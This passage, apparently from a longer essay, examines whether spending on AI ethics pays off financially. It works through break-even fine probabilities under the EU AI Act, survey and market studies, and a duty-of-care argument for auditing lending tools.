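| Fine avoided | $1.0 million | $5.40 million | $4.40 million | 440% |
| Fine and publicity | $1.0 million | $5.85 million | $4.85 million | 485% |
| Fine, publicity and cheaper testing | $1.3 million | $6.30 million | $5.00 million | 385% |

The last step lowers the ROI but makes the company $150,000 better off. The extra $300,000 earns 50 percent, which is good but below the average for the rest of the project. A manager who chose the version with the highest ROI would miss out on the $150,000.

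The cheaper testing also barely counts as an option, because the saving is certain and the company has no later decision to make. Bevilacqua and colleagues call the example a toy and acknowledge that the framework is "not backed by data". The framework is a useful list of possible benefits, but the 385 percent figure is not evidence that companies earn anything like that.

### When the fine is uncertain

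The example assumes that the company would certainly pay the fine without the platform and certainly avoid it with the platform. If the platform instead reduces the chance of a fine by p, the return from avoiding the fine is:

ROI = 5.4p − 1

The company breaks even when p is about 18.5 percent. If p is 5 percent, it loses 73 percent of what it spent. Huwyler's method in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) includes this step, multiplying the size of each possible loss by how often it is likely to happen in a year. IBM's *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator*, an online tool based on the Holistic Return on Ethics equation, has no field for probability, although a user could enter a fine already multiplied by its probability.

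Nobody knows the right value of p for AI rules because most of them are too new. Privacy law offers a rough comparison. According to noyb's *Data Protection Day*, only 1.3 percent of cases before European data protection authorities end in a fine. noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and its figure is a share of cases, not a company's annual risk of being fined. Still, it suggests that a calculation treating a fine as certain could be wrong by a large factor.

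The example is too pessimistic in counting only one year of protection. If the platform worked for five years with no running costs, the break-even reduction in risk would fall to about 4.5 percent a year. If publicity and cheaper testing were both certain, the full $1.3 million project would break even at a p of 7.4 percent, even with only one year of protection.

The fine is also out of date, because Bevilacqua and colleagues took 6 percent of revenue from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, the maximum is now 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, and 3 percent or €15 million for breaking most other rules. The higher figure normally applies, but small and medium-sized firms face the lower one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps" for everything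 except prohibited uses. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, these are somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

The imaginary company could therefore face very different maximum fines. The table treats one dollar as one euro and counts only the avoided fine.

| Case | Maximum fine | ROI if the fine were certain | Break-even p |
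|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $6 million | 440% | 18.5% |
| Most rules, small mid-cap | $3 million | 170% | 37% |
| Most rules, 750 or more employees | $15 million | 1,250% | 7.4% |
| Prohibited use, either size | $35 million | 3,050% | 3.2% |

Actual fines may be far below these limits. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how much harm it did and whether the company cooperated. If the $15 million fine were $1.5 million instead, break-even would rise from 7.4 to 74 percent. Authorities must also consider the company's precautions, so ethics spending could reduce a fine even when it fails to prevent the breach.

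The rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that decide who gets a loan, don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that buys a compliance platform in 2026 may wait years before the platform helps it avoid a fine under those rules.

### What 915 executives told IBM

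The most prominent evidence that ethics spending raises profits is the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine* (2025), a survey of 915 executives in 19 countries. IBM divided their organisations into four groups by the share of AI spending that went to ethics, from 5 percent or less in the bottom group to at least 10 percent in the top group. Operating profit attributed to AI was 34 percent higher in the top group than in the bottom group in 2023, and 30 percent higher on average over two years.

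The 30 percent gap is smaller than it may sound, because the survey measured how much AI had changed operating profit. AI could, for example, have raised profit by 7.8 percent in one group and 6 percent in the other.

A gap of that size could appear even if ethics spending had no effect. As with the firms that adopted machine learning, the groups may differ in other ways, and organisations with more experience of AI may both profit more from it and spend more on ethics. IBM partly agrees, saying that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit and that the relationship is most likely linked to how mature an organisation's use of AI is.

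The survey also can't show whether ethics spending or profits from AI came first. Organisations that had already made money from AI could afford more ethics staff. IBM asked about several years in a single survey, so the answers for 2023 depended on memory or old records and those for 2026 were forecasts.

The profits are also the executives' own estimates. An executive who believes in responsible AI may overestimate its benefits, just as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed. IBM has an interest in the answer too, and its report opens with links to its AI consulting and software. The figures may still be accurate, but a sceptical reader needs better evidence than a correlation between executives' answers.

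*Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier) describes another survey, in which company officials told Ohio State University researchers that responsible AI practices helped most with product quality, even more than with legal risk. This benefit is also self-reported, but it is plausible because testing a program for bias can also reveal ordinary errors. A company could check it by introducing audits in some randomly chosen AI projects before others, then comparing faults, complaints and costs.

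### Share prices, bank losses and privacy law

Some studies use outcomes other than executives' own estimates. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined share prices after 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Prices fell, and they fell further at small firms and after more recent failures. They fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by safety and privacy, and least after failures of fairness, a central concern of AI ethics.

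*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* reports a much larger average loss, 21 percent, but the 2024 study covers only five American firms. One firm losing 85 percent and four losing 5 percent each would give the same average. Even with a reliable estimate of what a failure costs, a company could not calculate the return on ethics spending without knowing how many failures the spending prevents.

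Evidence from banks comes closer to answering the question. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 36 large American banking groups. When a bank's investment in AI was one standard deviation higher, its losses from fraud, system failures, disputes with clients and similar problems were 24 percent higher, or about $12 million a quarter for the median bank. The increase was larger at banks with weak risk management.

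Better controls would be worth up to $48 million a year to that bank if they prevented the whole increase, but they would probably prevent only part of it. Well-managed banks may also differ from others in ways the study didn't measure, and risk management covers much more than AI ethics. Still, the study is good evidence that companies using more AI have more to gain from careful controls.

Investors seem to have reached a similar conclusion when ChatGPT appeared. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared American companies outside the technology sector by their ESG scores, which rate how well firms manage environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the worst-rated fifth did about 4 percentage points worse than those in the best-rated fifth. The difference was larger among companies more exposed to AI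 and was most closely related to privacy and data security scores.

Most of the penalty fell on the worst-rated companies. Differences between average and excellent ones were small and not statistically significant, which suggests that fixing serious weaknesses is worth more to shareholders than becoming a leader in ethics. But ESG scores measure much more than AI ethics, and a company can't assume that buying an audit will raise its share price.

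In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought shares in poorly rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against highly rated ones gained about 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for risk, but the gain looks too large for that. If the annual return investors demand on a share with a steady dividend rises from 5 to 5.2 percent, the share price falls by about 4 percent. A 4 percent fall therefore implies an extra return of roughly 0.2 percentage points a year, while the portfolio earned about 24 points a year. Luck or unexpectedly good news probably explains most of the gain. Investors who avoided the poorly rated companies because of their ratings missed it.

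Investors also seem to respond to only some kinds of AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* to track different risks in the news. News about information, governance and regulation had the clearest effect on share returns, and the study concludes that pricing varies by type of risk.

Privacy law provides evidence on the cost of compulsory spending. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies more and less exposed to European markets before and after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent, but their sales did not. The law raised wage bills and other expenses, and firms patented more inventions in related fields.

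This is evidence against the idea that such spending quickly pays for itself. It doesn't show that any one firm would have been better off ignoring the law, since it would have risked a fine. A firm may also win customers by protecting privacy when its rivals don't, but it loses that advantage when the law requires every firm to do the same.

### Ethics spending as a complementary investment

Supporters can reply that these studies look for profits too soon. Their argument resembles the wider case that gains from AI come late, and it needs four things to be true:

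1. AI pays off fully only when companies also invest in skills and procedures.
2. Ethics spending is one of those investments.
3. Its benefits last long enough to arrive late.
4. The company that pays for it receives enough of the benefits.

The history of electric motors and computers supports the view that firms need skills and procedures to benefit from new technology. The evidence for AI is weaker, since even Danish employers that combined chatbots with training saw no change in pay or staffing.

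It is less clear that ethics spending belongs on the list. The bank study supports including risk controls, and the share-price study supports including privacy and data security. In IBM's survey, 56 percent of organisations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as important barriers to using AI, which suggests that ethics work could increase adoption. American plant managers in an earlier government survey more often mentioned cost. The evidence for oversight boards is even weaker, and 53 percent of executives surveyed by IBM said their governing bodies for AI ethics were ineffective.

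There is little direct evidence on whether the gains from spending on AI ethics are delayed. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, found that AI standards raised companies' value gradually as the standards matured. But technical standards, such as those for exchanging data, encouraged investment in AI, while frameworks for privacy and effects on society discouraged it. The study is therefore better evidence of delayed gains from AI standards in general than from ethics.

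Spending on AI ethics can also bring late benefits only if what it bought is still useful by then. An audit of one model may be of little use after the company replaces that model. Firms' gains from computers peaked after seven years, and if ethics knowledge lost 40 percent of its value each year, less than 3 percent would remain by that point. Training people to find problems in any model should last longer, as it did at DEC, where trained staff kept an expert system useful through years of changes.

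How much of the benefit a company keeps depends on the kind of benefit. It receives the full saving from an avoided fine or fraud. But an auditor it trains can leave for a rival, and if careful companies make the public more willing to trust AI, their less careful competitors gain customers too. Innovators generally keep only a small share of the value they create, and there is no obvious reason to expect ethics spending to be different.

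The argument is therefore fairly strong for security, accuracy and fraud controls at companies that use a lot of AI, but speculative for ethics programmes as a whole. It would be more convincing if its supporters predicted a specific result by a specific date. For example, a company could predict that audited systems will have fewer costly failures within three years, and stop using the delay as an excuse if they don't.

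### Who gets the benefit

An avoided fine benefits the company but not society, because the government loses what the company saves. Society benefits when the spending prevents harm, but the company may leave that benefit out of its calculation.

Suppose a lender's AI tool would wrongly reject 1,000 loan applicants who can't borrow elsewhere. Each applicant would lose $2,000, and the lender would lose $300 in profit on each loan. A $1 million audit would fix the problem. Without it, the lender would face a 5 percent chance of a $3 million fine. The table shows the effect of paying for the audit, without discounting.

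| | Lender | Applicants | Government | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audit | −$1.00 million | | | −$1.00 million |
| Loans to good applicants | +$0.30 million | +$2.00 million | | +$2.30 million |
| Expected fine avoided | +$0.15 million | | −$0.15 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **−$0.55 million** | **+$2.00 million** | **−$0.15 million** | **+$1.30 million** |

The audit's private return is minus 55 percent and its social return is 130 percent. A lender that cared only about profit would skip the audit, although society would gain more than twice its cost.

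If the chance of a fine is 5 percent, the fine would have to be $14 million for the lender's audit to break even, far above the $3 million limit for a small mid-cap of the size in the earlier example. With the limit unchanged, regulators would have to raise the chance of a fine to about 23 percent. The low limit protects smaller companies from ruin but weakens their financial reason to prevent harm.

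The private return can also exceed the social return. If a company buys an ethics certificate that wins customers from an equally careful rival, the company profits, but society gains little from the money spent. This is plausible because the largest group in IBM's survey saw AI ethics mainly as a way to stand out in the market. A certificate benefits society more if it helps customers avoid careless companies.

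### Spending that a company owes

Some people think profit is the wrong place to start, because a company that uses AI to make decisions about people owes them reasonable care, especially when they haven't agreed to the risk and can't easily avoid it. On this view, an applicant's claim to fair treatment doesn't get weaker when the chance of a fine falls from 20 to 5 percent, just as restaurants have a duty to keep their kitchens clean even if inspectors rarely visit.

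*Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Ganapini, Berente and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 34 managers. Some gave instrumental reasons for spending on AI ethics, such as avoiding costs or winning business, while others appealed to doing the right thing or to their company's values. Reggie Townsend, who leads data ethics at the software company SAS, told IBM's researchers that sometimes "you just have to take action because it's the right action to take".

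Ganapini and colleagues see weaknesses in both instrumental and value-based reasons, and recommend combining them. Instrumental reasons lead to concrete work with measurable results, but they encourage short-term thinking and can look insincere, which damages the trust the spending was meant to build. Value-based reasons encourage companies to look further ahead, but often produce vague commitments without a clear plan.

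Combining the two kinds of reason is sensible when they agree, but it doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. In IBM's survey, 62 percent of executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values. The lender in the example should cancel its audit if ethics spending is only an investment, but if the lender owes applicants a fair decision, it should pay for the audit or stop using the tool.

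The main objection to the duty view is that it leaves unclear how much care is enough. No company can remove every risk, and money spent on a tiny one might prevent more harm elsewhere. Managers are also spending shareholders' money. These are good reasons to limit the duty to reasonable care, but companies still have that duty, because shareholders have no right to profits made by wrongly harming other people.

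A company that accepts the duty can still benefit from comparing how much harm each safeguard prevents per dollar. One financial firm in IBM's case studies checked all 165 inputs to its credit-scoring model and removed three that had no causal link to a person's ability to repay. The case study doesn't report whether the review made money. On the duty view, the firm had good reason to do the review anyway, and the number of applicants who got a fairer decision would be a more useful figure than the financial return.
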